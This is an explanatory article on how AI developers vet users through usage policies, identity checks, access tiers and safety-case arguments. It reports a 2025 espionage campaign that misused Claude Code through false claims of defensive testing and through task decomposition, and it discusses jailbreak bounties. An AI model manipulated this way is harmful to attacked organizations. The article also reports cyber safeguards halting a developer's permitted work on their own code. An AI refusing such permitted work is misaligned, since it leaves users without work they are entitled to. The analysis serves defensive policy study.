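# Vetting the Users of AI Models: Usage Policies, Customer Checks and Access Tiers

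## What vetted access to AI models is

Vetted access means reserving some of an AI model's abilities for customers the developer has checked. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, run their models on computers they control and sell access over the internet, so they can decide what each account can do. Most people who open an account get a model that declines certain requests, chiefly in cybersecurity and biology. Someone who provides identity documents, describes their work and accepts extra conditions may get the same requests answered.

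Vetted access is new and most developed in computer security, where the strongest models now help both people who repair software and people who break into it. By June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were settling on "selective access" for such models, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. This lets the two companies earn money from abilities they might otherwise hold back, and leaves them to decide which defenders get the best tools.

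Developers also use vetted access to argue that a model with a dangerous ability is acceptable to release because only certain people can use that ability. It is easiest to see in a safety case how much depends on this claim.

### Users in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. The method formally entered the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for AI, and regulators of railways and petrochemical plants later adopted it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives (what "safe enough" means), arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and scope (the conditions under which the case holds).

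Buhl and colleagues treat who can access a model, and in what ways, as part of scope and a key element of the model's setting. Their sketch, written for a system typical of 2024, has a model open to anyone with a free online account. This open access was acceptable because the sketch used an inability argument, which holds that the model is too weak to cause serious harm even if it tries. They expected this argument to stop holding as models improved, after which developers would have to argue that nobody will use the models' dangerous abilities to cause serious harm.

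In April 2026, Anthropic held its model Claude Mythos Preview back from general release and gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing. According to *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's page for the program, the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers). One way to argue that people will not misuse such a model is to specify who its users are. A statement about who uses a system, where and for what is called a deployment-context assumption.

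Suppose a model can write working exploits, which are pieces of code that use a software flaw to break into a system. Its developer judges the model acceptable because only authorized testers, people with the owner's permission to attack a system, can unlock that ability. The developer argues that criminals cannot get exploits from the model, since it refuses everyone who has not passed the check, and that those who have passed attack only what they are allowed to attack. The evidence is the results of attempts to get around the refusals and the records of the checks. If one approved tester sells a login to a criminal, the argument fails, even though the model and its test scores have not changed.

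Assumptions about who uses a model can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. A developer can measure what a model can do before releasing it, but no benchmark can show who will be using it in six months. Buhl and colleagues therefore want a safety case to list the changes that would call for a new one, such as wider access. Project Glasswing widened access within two months. It began with roughly 50 partners in early April, and in June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more.

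*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), gives vetting a more modest role, listing access restrictions as one layer of defense alongside training a model to refuse and monitoring how people use it. The paper proposes that developers write out why the layers together are sufficient, identify the key assumptions in that argument, and have a red team (people who play the attacker) try to break them, with extra advantages such as full knowledge of the defenses. Its example is the assumption that refusal training holds. Red teams should also test the assumption that users are who the developer thinks they are.

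### Four instruments and a default block

Developers have four instruments for making the assumption true, and they build them on top of one another.

The usage policy, or acceptable use policy, is the developer's set of rules on what customers may do with a model. It applies to every customer, vetted or not.

A know-your-customer (KYC) check verifies a customer's identity and assesses their risk, before and during service. Banks use these checks to keep out money launderers, and AI developers have borrowed the name and much of the procedure. KYC checks have two common forms. Identity verification matches a living person to a government document. Anthropic, for example, asks for the physical passport, driver's license or identity card and may ask for a live selfie, according to its help page *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Business verification matches an organization to official records,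 so the applicant supplies a legal name, an address and a registration or tax number.

"Verified organization" is OpenAI's name for the status a customer gets after such a check. OpenAI introduced it in April 2025 for customers of its API, the interface through which programmers call a model from their own software. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) described it as a way to get access to advanced models by providing a government-issued ID. Each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days, and OpenAI's stated purpose was "to mitigate unsafe use of AI", according to IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025). Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew it was a "baby step" and that anyone who thought a lock on the front door was enough had a false sense of security. She was right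 that the check is limited, since it establishes who someone is but not what they do for a living. OpenAI has since made the check more flexible, with some products requiring business verification, some identity verification and some both, according to its *API Organization Verification*.

A trusted-access program relaxes a model's restrictions for applicants who pass extra checks, usually including some evidence about their work (the criteria come in "Checking that a customer does security work"). OpenAI runs Trusted Access for Cyber, and Anthropic runs the Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states the principle that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". In practice this means access tiers, levels of permission that each unlock certain abilities under certain conditions. Anthropic has three.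 Defense Access covers work such as analyzing malware and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Red Team Access adds exploit development and authorized break-in tests. Specialized Access is for testing systems like power grids and flight software.

Vetting would be pointless if the ordinary model answered the same questions. Developers therefore use classifiers, automated filters that screen requests or answers and block or flag some of them, and make exceptions for vetted customers. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company's generally available models have safeguards that block most cyber work, and that the program lifts part of the block for those who qualify.

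In an example from OpenAI, a user without special status asks GPT-5.5 to build a demonstration exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Instead of the exploit, the user gets either a notice that the chat was flagged for possible cybersecurity risk, with a pointer to Trusted Access for Cyber, or a safer substitute, such as a script that checks whether a site runs the vulnerable version.

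Anthropic's two models from June 2026 are the clearest example of vetted access, because they differ almost only in who can use them and which safeguards apply. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the two share the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 is for everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 is for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. When Fable 5's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user was notified. Anthropic said this affected fewer than 5 percent of sessions. It lifted the cyber safeguards for Mythos 5. It also planned a separate program for biologists that would lift the biology safeguards but keep the cyber ones, so an exemption in one field would not extend to the other.

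If the public model and the restricted model are the same model, limiting an ability to vetted people depends partly on classifiers. Anyone who gets past the filters on Fable 5 has, for that moment, something close to Mythos 5 without having passed an identity check. Anthropic's evidence for the filters at launch was good but incomplete. An outside bug bounty, which pays people for finding weaknesses, ran for over 1,000 hours without turning up a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats the safeguards across the board), but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief early test. Anthropic conceded that preventing all universal jailbreaks is probably impossible, and said it aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale. A safety case that rests on vetting therefore also needs an argument that the filters work, which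 even a perfect identity check would not support.

Approved users also remain subject to the other layers. The usage policy applies in full to every member of the Cyber Verification Program, and Anthropic prohibits some acts in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service until it fails) and mass destruction of data. With some exemptions, members must also accept data retention, which lets Anthropic keep their prompts and answers for a time to investigate misuse. OpenAI's usage policies apply to its trusted users too.

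The layers can conflict, which baffles people who don't know there are several. In November 2026 a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for simple security holes in the developer's own project. Claude found one that took a single line to fix, and then the cyber safeguards ended the work. Cornelißen (2026) describes the case in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* and points out that the usage policy in force since November 12 allows security research on systems people own or operate, and states that a block is not in itself a violation. The developer was therefore blocked without having broken a rule. The October 2026 text of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) had listed finding vulnerabilities in one's own source code among the things any user could do, but a later version of the page has a shorter list without that item. The developer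 finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run without access checks. This is one person's experience, but the account drew more than 500 points on the programmers' forum Hacker News, so the annoyance is probably not rare.

### From the request to the requester

Providers check users because, for much of this work, a filter cannot tell good requests from bad by their text alone. Finding software flaws is a dual-use capability, meaning it can serve both protective and harmful ends. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could come from someone about to patch the code or from someone about to break into a system that runs it. A better classifier would not help, because the words are the same in both cases.

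*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) illustrates the problem with the question of which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, and so might someone who wants a virus that evades the immune system. A filter that sees only the text must treat both the same way, so it will either refuse the researcher (an over-refusal) or help the attacker (an under-refusal). Attackers can make under-refusal more likely through decomposition, which means splitting a plainly harmful question into a series of innocuous ones. Asking users for their reasons in the chat does not help much, since anyone can claim to work at a hospital.

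Wybitul proposes getting the missing context from a source the user cannot easily fake, such as an ID check, an institutional affiliation or a government certificate. The system still classifies each request by content, but it uses the category to look up which credential is required and then checks whether the account has it. Grey-zone categories stay closed by default, so an attacker needs "legitimate credentials rather than clever prompting".

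Wybitul argues that for over-refusals this is a strict improvement. If the developer demands verification only where it would otherwise refuse, nobody is worse off and some people gain access. That is sound, but only if the refusals already exist. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, likened the general character of Mythos Preview to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which had no blocking cyber safeguards. Later Claude models do have them. The verification program helps security workers get past those blocks, but they did not have to apply for access with Opus 4.6. Newer models are also more dangerous, so the added friction may well be justified, but it belongs to what Wybitul treats separately as the burden of preventing under-refusals.

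Wybitul estimates that verification would add little friction overall. He calculates from Anthropic's published usage data that requiring it for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 percent of queries, compared with the roughly 0.5 percent that one existing classifier system already wrongly refused. The burden would be uneven, since most users never ask about pathogens and a virologist may do so all day. Wybitul did not test the framework, and it does not resolve the one-person version of the dilemma. A credential helps establish who is asking but is much less help in establishing why, so a licensed tester could still use the model against the wrong target.

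A developer can reduce the risk of misuse without vetting users by limiting what the model returns. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the greatest risk comes from direct access, where a malicious user can try to steer the model. Anthropic therefore also offers Mythos 5 inside products that return only a fixed kind of result, such as a suggested patch for the customer's own code, and give the customer no way to ask for an exploit. These products suit a hospital that wants its software fixed but not a professional security tester, whose job is to produce the attack, so the developer still has to check who the testers are.

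### Timeline

- April 2025: OpenAI introduces Verified Organization status for API customers.
- February 5, 2026: OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot.
- April 7, 2026: Anthropic announces Project Glasswing and limits Claude Mythos Preview to its partners.
- June 9, 2026: Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted defenders. (For that month's government restrictions, see "When governments decide who may be a customer".)
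- October 6, 2026: Anthropic replaces the single access level of its Cyber Verification Program with three tiers.

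## What the claim "users are vetted professionals" has to show

Suppose a hospital hires a penetration-testing firm to break into its patient portal and report the security flaws. An AI developer has already approved the firm for exploit work. One of the firm's testers asks the developer's model for an exploit against the portal, and the model writes one. The developer's safety case relies on the claim that only vetted professionals get such answers. Whether the claim was true this time depends on seven things.

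| Part | What must be true | Evidence that would support it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The person is who they say they are | A government ID matched to a live face | The developer or its contractor |
| Affiliation | The person belongs to the approved organization | Personnel records, a company email address | The customer; the developer sees the address |
| Profession | The person does this kind of work | Certifications, published findings, past test reports | The customer and certifying bodies; the developer if it asks |
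| Purpose | The target's owner has authorized this use | A signed contract naming systems and dates | The customer and its client |
| Personal reliability | The person will not misuse the access | Background checks and past conduct, both indirect | Nobody |
| Exclusive use | Nobody else uses the account | Logins tied to a physical device, device and network logs | The developer and the customer, each in part |
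| Continued validity | All of the above is still true today | Fresh checks, prompt notice of departures and expired contracts | The customer first; the developer if someone tells it |

Each part can be false while the others are true. Continued validity, for example, can fail even if the other six parts are all true on the day the firm applies, because one of them can lapse a month later without anyone telling the developer.

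### One tester and one hospital

Identity is the part of the claim a developer can check best. When Anthropic verifies someone, a contractor called Persona collects and holds the ID and selfie, and Anthropic can view those records when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. But Anthropic asks for these details from the person who files the application, and each organization files only one. An administrator can then add colleagues without reapplying, up to 75 people in the Red Team tier, which covers exploit development. Most of what the developer knows about a tester who didn't file the application comes from her employer. If she got her job with someone else's passport, she may still be skilled and doing authorized work, but the developer will have the wrong name if it needs to find her.

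A testing firm knows who works for it, while the developer mostly sees an email address. Anthropic tells organizations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply, so a hospital can't lend its tester one of its own seats. But a freelancer who helped the firm last spring may still have a working company address. She is a real tester using her real name, but she no longer works for the firm and nobody there supervises her.

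It is easier to prove a firm's profession than a person's. Anthropic accepts a single proof in a testing firm's own name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a published flaw. This is good evidence about the firm, but the firm also employs salespeople and bookkeepers. Anthropic lets the firm add only people on the testing team named in its application. Anthropic would have to ask the firm to find out whether a bookkeeper has ended up on that team.

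The contract between the hospital and the firm is the evidence that counts for purpose. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Overview* limits members to systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test, and makes the customer responsible for staying within the approved scope. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorizes each test in advance. A firm that works for clients needs a separate approval for each service it sells, and its application describes how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive. That approval covers the service in general, including for future clients, so it can't establish that this hospital agreed to this test.

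Work can also fall outside a legitimate purpose without anyone acting in bad faith. Suppose an outside supplier owns the portal's login page, and the hospital never had the right to authorize an attack on it. The tester is who she says she is and is doing her job, but the target is still unauthorized. OpenAI's policy covers this case, since it counts work that exceeds the authorization granted as abuse. Its filters are unlikely to catch it, because nothing in the request shows who owns the login page.

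Personal reliability is a prediction, which is why nobody holds the evidence for it. A background check reveals what someone did and got caught for. For the Red Team tier, Anthropic relies on an attestation that the firm runs such checks, meaning the firm's own signed statement, which the developer may not verify. A tester with a clean record and a valid contract could do the hospital's job properly and keep a copy of the exploit to sell. ("Malicious insiders in approved organizations" covers real cases.)

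A user's affiliation is weak evidence of reliability. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes know-your-customer checks for researchers with legitimate needs, and suggests that safeguards can apply to new anonymous accounts but be removed for enterprise customers. It also describes how governments protect sensitive knowledge about biological weapons, with security clearances, reliability programs and continuous monitoring of the people involved. An enterprise account is much weaker evidence of reliability than a clearance, because it shows that a company pays its bills and wants to avoid lawsuits, but very little about any one of its employees.

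Some good technical evidence supports exclusive use. Since September 1, 2026, OpenAI has required individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential stored in a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. This stops a thief abroad who has stolen a password, but it doesn't stop a colleague who borrows the tester's unlocked laptop, whose activity would look normal in the developer's logs. OpenAI also lets approved customers run the model inside automated software pipelines. The user is then a program, and exclusive use has to extend to everyone who can give it instructions.

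Someone may also force an honest customer to share access. The early October 2026 version of Anthropic's program page listed the risk that access "could be compelled" where the applicant operates as one factor Anthropic weighs when it turns organizations down. Checks on the individual tester would not reveal this risk.

Finally, the facts stay true for different lengths of time. A passport is valid for years, a job can end on any day, and the hospital's permission may last only two weeks. Suppose that permission ends on Friday, and on Monday the tester reruns the exploit to get a better screenshot for her report. The attack is no longer authorized, even though she works for the same firm and uses the same laptop. The developer's file on her was accurate when it was compiled, but the customer, who learns of every change first, has little reason to report one quickly.

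In this example, the developer's evidence is strongest for identity and weakest for purpose and reliability, which bear most directly on misuse. An identity check is still worth having. OpenAI's reason for it is traceability. Someone who knows the developer has their passport on file may be deterred from misuse, and investigators know whom to look for if it happens. But deterrence and investigation provide only part of the support needed for a safety case that requires the harm never to happen.

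### Most users, every user, no malicious user

The seven parts concern one person, but a safety case has to cover every user. It is easy to confuse three claims: that most users are vetted, that every user is vetted, and that no vetted user is malicious.

Showing that most users are vetted can be enough when the harm grows with the number of bad users. For example, a developer that keeps out nine in ten would-be fraudsters probably prevents a good deal of fraud.

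Rare catastrophic misuse is different because one person is enough to cause it. Suppose 10,000 people can use a dangerous ability and the developer has vetted 99 percent of them. Someone planning to shut down a power grid will look for a way in that avoids the check, so the attackers will be concentrated among the 100 unvetted users. The developer therefore learns almost nothing about the attackers from the 99 percent figure.

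The claim that every user is vetted closes that gap if it is true, but one stolen login makes it false. It also depends on what "user" means. Anthropic sets no default limit on the number of users in its Defense tier, and on its Team plans, approval gives access to everyone in the organization. A developer can truthfully say it has vetted every customer after checking only a small share of the people who use the model.

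The claim "no vetted user is malicious" is about the accuracy of the check, which is separate from its coverage. A program could vet every user and still approve a spy, or approve only trustworthy people and still let in an outsider with a lost password. An argument that vetting rules out catastrophic misuse therefore has to show both that every user is vetted and that no vetted user is malicious. Even that is not quite enough, because a trustworthy user under threat can do the same damage as a spy. The argument has to show that nobody who can reach the ability, by whatever route, will use it to cause a catastrophe.

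OpenAI has written down a claim very close to this one. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its document on severe risks, gives three claims a developer can make about malicious users:

- Robustness: they cannot get the dangerous ability out of the model, because it refuses and resists jailbreaks.
- Usage monitoring: people and software catch them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale.
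- Trust-based access: the people who gain access will not use the model in a way that risks severe harm.

For robustness and monitoring, OpenAI suggests several tests, including expert red-teaming, public jailbreak bounties, and counting how many accounts a red-teamer can create undetected. For trust-based access it suggests one, which is to widen access in stages and watch carefully for abuse. That should turn up abuse that happens often. It is poorly suited to someone who plans a single attack and behaves like a model customer until then. So the claim that demands the most has the thinnest test. (In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the 2025 text is a guide to its thinking at the time.)

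OpenAI doesn't rely on trust alone, however. It requires at least one of the three claims to address each plausible known route to severe harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) likewise lists access for authenticated groups as one safeguard among several, next to refusal training, monitoring and removing dangerous knowledge from the model. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for its cyber program, says the extra identification it collects is "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and works in combination with other safeguards.

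Approved users get fewer refusals by design, so the developer can no longer rely on robustness for the abilities a program unlocks. That leaves trust and monitoring, and monitoring has the same problem as filters, because the hospital tester's requests and a thief's can be word for word the same.

The most promising repair is probably to give up on "no vetted user is malicious", which nobody can show, and argue that a malicious vetted user could not get as far as a catastrophe before someone noticed and cut them off. That makes the argument depend on what each tier unlocks, how much one account can do in a day, and how quickly a person reads the alerts. A developer can measure all of these. ("How to test a vetting system and estimate its failures" covers how to put numbers on them.)

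### Google DeepMind's access review

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat vetting as one layer of defense and also describe how a developer could run the review. They borrow heavily from banking and split the work into a policy on uses and a policy on users.

The developer first decides which uses should get the dual-use ability at all, by weighing costs against benefits and by threat modeling, which means working out who might cause harm and by what steps. Applicants then submit a statement of intended use. Shah and colleagues compare this to the requirement at many universities that researchers submit plans for dual-use experiments to a review body. A developer can check somewhat less than a university can, because it reviews strangers and sees only what they type, while a university reviews its own staff and can visit their labs.

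After approval, the developer checks whether the customer's requests over time match the stated purpose. The warning signs come from finance:

- connections from sanctioned or high-risk countries, a signal that may be trustworthy only if the developer also bans VPNs, which disguise a user's location
- usage that jumps or changes abruptly
- a change in who owns the account.

The paper also suggests limits on fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's own data. A customer might have to hand over the dataset for an internal team to test, so that nobody adds dangerous abilities without the developer's knowledge. It also proposes penalties for evasion, including jailbreaking and letting unauthorized people into an account. The precedent is the American rule that banks report transactions above $10,000 in a day. Customers split their transactions to stay under the limit, so lawmakers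 made the splitting itself a crime.

The policy on users covers who they are and whether to trust them. Shah and colleagues suggest that developers ask for a government ID, check media coverage and lists of known terrorists, and review the person's past queries for a record of safe use. Banks go further with riskier customers and may ask a company to name everyone who ultimately owns it.

Of the seven parts, this process covers identity directly and gives the most attention to purpose, through the statement and the later comparison with real requests. Both of those checks rely on what the applicant says, and neither involves the hospital. Penalties for sharing an account and alerts about ownership help with exclusive use. Monitoring helps with continued validity, though it would probably miss a tester changing jobs, even if it caught a firm changing hands.

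The checks on a user's reliability are watchlists and past queries. These may work for someone with a long history of ordinary use. But a new customer has no history, and an honest penetration tester's history is full of requests for ways to break into things.

The paper discusses affiliation and profession mostly by analogy. It mentions American guidance that companies making synthetic DNA should verify that a customer is a legitimate member of the scientific community, but the checks the paper suggests for AI developers include no proof of employment or qualifications. The review would establish the name of the tester at the hospital's testing firm and what she said she planned to do, and it could approve the bookkeeper on the same terms.

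The paper also considers when to check. One option is to put the unlocked model behind a separate, secured connection that only approved users can reach. Another, close to Wybitul's proposal, is to look up a person's permission only when a request touches a dual-use ability. That helps with continued validity because the system can consult today's record instead of last spring's, but the record will be out of date if nobody has told the developer that the freelancer left.

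## What a usage policy can and cannot enforce

Few users of an AI model go through a review like the one Shah and colleagues describe. Everyone else only accepts a usage policy, which the developer also relies on when it cuts off an approved tester who attacked the wrong system. A safety case can rely on the policy only as far as the developer can detect violations, which is much easier for some rules than for others.

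### Bans and conditions

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who sends anything to Claude. Its longest part is a list of outright bans, including weapons design, attacks on power grids, tracking people without their consent and election disinformation. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since November 20, and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) cover many of the same uses in fewer words. The three companies differ more in what they allow under certain conditions.

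| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal legal, medical or financial advice | A qualified person reviews it first, and the recipient learns that AI was involved | A licensed professional takes an appropriate part, where the advice requires a license | No misleading claims of expertise |
| Decisions about jobs, loans or housing | The same two conditions | A human reviews high-stakes actions | A human supervises decisions that damage someone's rights |
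| Policing and national security | Bans police decisions and surveillance, but may tailor contracts for some governments | Requires OpenAI's approval | No specific rule |
| Other exceptions | Verification programs for security and life sciences | Case by case, for one partner and one use | Google may allow educational, scientific or artistic uses, among others |

The reviewer Anthropic requires must have the training or experience to judge the answer, and a license where the law requires one. Some decisions in a person's favor, such as paying an insurance claim, need no review. In 2025 these conditions applied only to consumer products, according to Anthropic's *Usage policy update*. They now apply to anyone who uses Claude for such a recommendation, including a company screening its own job applicants.

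In effect, Anthropic requires a professional here but doesn't check that there is one. Suppose a rental agency asks Claude to rank 40 applicants for an apartment. The agency meets the main condition if an experienced agent reads the ranking and is free to change it, but breaks the rule if it sends out rejections straight from the ranking. Anthropic receives the same request either way, and the policy doesn't require the agency to report who reviewed the ranking.

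A developer can enforce a rule fairly well when the breach appears in the text. For example, someone who asks for sexual images of children breaks the rule by asking. When a rule depends on facts outside the conversation, such as who owns a server or whether an expert read the answer, the developer mostly relies on the user's honesty. The most important rule for vetted access, that a tester needs the owner's permission, depends on such facts.

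Some bans in usage policies make it harder for outsiders to check a developer's claims. Anthropic prohibits jailbreaking without its authorization, and OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing". Independent researchers who try to get past the safeguards therefore risk losing their accounts. Anyone judging a safety case should ask whether the people who tested the model needed the developer's permission.

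### Location and ownership

Region rules depend on who the customer is, regardless of what the customer wants to do. Anthropic does not sell to companies based in China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, among other places. Some of these companies kept getting access through subsidiaries in other countries, according to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). Anthropic worried that governments like China's can legally compel companies under their control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever those companies operate.

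In September 2025 Anthropic therefore extended the rule to any company that is more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions, as the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. A number gives the developer something to check. But Anthropic is worried about control, and ownership is only a rough guide to that. A Singapore startup with a 51 percent Chinese parent is out. One with a 45 percent Chinese shareholder who picks the chief executive passes the ownership test. The word "indirectly" also obliges someone to trace the owners of the owners, which is work that a signup form can't do. ("Checking who a customer is" covers the checks that can.)

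### From accepting the terms to losing the account

A usage policy becomes part of a contract when a customer accepts the terms. To enforce it, the developer then has to notice a breach. To find breaches, Anthropic uses its own detection systems and reports from users, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). Google says on a help page that it uses a mix of automated systems and human review.

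If Anthropic finds or suspects a violation, it may warn the user, slow down or limit the account, suspend it or close it. Google notifies the user after confirming a violation. If the violations continue, it may restrict the person's use of its AI products or of the whole Google account, which for many people also holds their email and photos.

Someone who thinks Anthropic banned them wrongly can appeal by logging in with the banned account and filling out a form, and the company's safeguards team looks into the case. The grounds for a ban in Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* include repeated violations of the usage policy, but also signing up from an unsupported location.

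Suing the customer is the last resort. A developer can claim breach of contract, but it must know the customer's real name, and a court must be able to reach them. That may work against a company that negotiated its terms, but someone who signed up with a throwaway email address loses only the account and can open another. Anthropic forbids this, though someone who has ignored its other rules is unlikely to follow this one. An identity check helps because a banned person can change their email address much more easily than their face.

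### What 11 million bans prove

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, the latest period for which it has published a count. That is nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. Its earliest published count, for late 2024, was 1.1 million.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
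| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The counts show that Anthropic enforces its rules on a large scale and that it makes mistakes, since it reversed 42,000 bans in six months. Appeals succeeded about three times as often as before, which may mean that Anthropic wrongly banned more people or that it reviewed appeals more generously. Dividing the 42,000 reversals by the 11.4 million bans does not give the error rate, because about 96 percent of banned accounts never appealed, and some of those may have been banned by mistake.

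The counts don't measure the misuse Anthropic missed, and a rise in them could reflect either more misuse or better detection. Anthropic can't calculate what share of violators it catches without knowing how many there are. The number of accounts is also a poor guide to the number of people, because one person can open thousands.

Anthropic publishes no breakdown of its bans by reason, so an account opened from an unsupported country counts the same as one used for weapons research. Part of the rise in bans may come from a wider definition. Anthropic described its figures for early 2025 as bans for breaking the usage policy, but by January 2026 it was also listing breaches of its terms of service and its region policy.

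In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic reported that customers it had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms brought in 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). That is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of $33.2 billion. Many of those breaches may have been commercial and harmless. Still, some rule-breakers are evidently big customers, and Anthropic, which decides how strictly to enforce the rules, loses money when it enforces them. It warned investors that stricter enforcement could reduce its growth.

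### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that spies had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group broke into a small number of its targets.

The operators had told Claude that they worked for a legitimate cybersecurity firm and were doing defensive testing. They also split the work into pieces that each looked harmless. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it traced the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations and coordinated with the authorities.

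The usage policy already prohibited all of this, and the region rules should presumably have kept the group from having accounts. But the model had no way to check who the operators were, so they could lie about their profession and purpose. The policy gave Anthropic clear grounds to ban them, but by the time it did, they had already broken into some of their targets.

A trusted-access program would have made the lie more expensive by requiring proof of the claim, but a government can afford a front company with a website and a few real employees.

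More recent evidence is mildly encouraging, because the attackers Anthropic caught were mostly using weaker models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas from hacking to biological misuse. Only one case involved Claude Fable or a Mythos-class model, and it was a case of illicit distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train another one. However, Fable 5 had been out for less than three months by the end of that period, and the report covers only a selection of notable cases that Anthropic detected.

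### The customer's customers

Many people use a model through a product such as a tutoring app or a hospital's help desk, and the developer's contract is with the company behind that product. Developers therefore make that company, their customer, responsible for its users. In its terms for American schools, Anthropic requires that "Customer and its Users" comply with the usage policy. The October 2025 version of Google's rules for cloud customers requires them not to let their end users break the rules.

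The obligation to follow a usage policy extends to people the developer may be unable to identify. Suppose a tutoring company sends questions from 200,000 students through one account, and one student asks for help writing ransomware. The developer may well catch the request, but unless the company labels each student's traffic, it can't tell which student to ban. It can ask the company to deal with the student, or it can close the account and cut off all 200,000. If the company bought its access through a cloud provider, there is another business between the developer and the student.

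OpenAI now requires its approval for services that give other people direct access to its models, but not for every app that uses one. "Keeping access with the approved people after approval" covers how developers approve customers' products, and "How outsiders get in through false, bought or stolen accounts" covers resellers who deliberately hide their buyers.

### When the customer rejects the rules

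Unlike spies, who pretend to accept usage rules, the US Defense Department openly objected to Anthropic's. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, but the Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes.

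The disagreement was largely about who sets the limit. Under "all lawful purposes", the limit is the law, and the government's lawyers are the first to interpret it. A government can reasonably object to a supplier that wants a say in military decisions. But a supplier that drops its conditions can no longer claim in a safety case that the model won't be used in the ways they prohibited, only that such use would be legal.

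After the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This restricted the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. The government used two separate legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

Anthropic won the first case on August 27, 2026, when Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had retaliated against the company in violation of the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and had denied it the due process that the Fifth Amendment requires. *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*, by the blogger CDR Salamander (2026), quotes the key passages from CNN. The Pentagon remained free to stop buying Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) interprets the ruling to mean that a customer can reject a vendor's terms and the vendor can refuse the customer's demands, but the government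 can't use its other powers to punish the refusal.

Anthropic lost the second case on September 25, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. This was the first full court test of that designation's restrictions. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to see the continued integration of Claude into its systems as a national-security risk that the law covers. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

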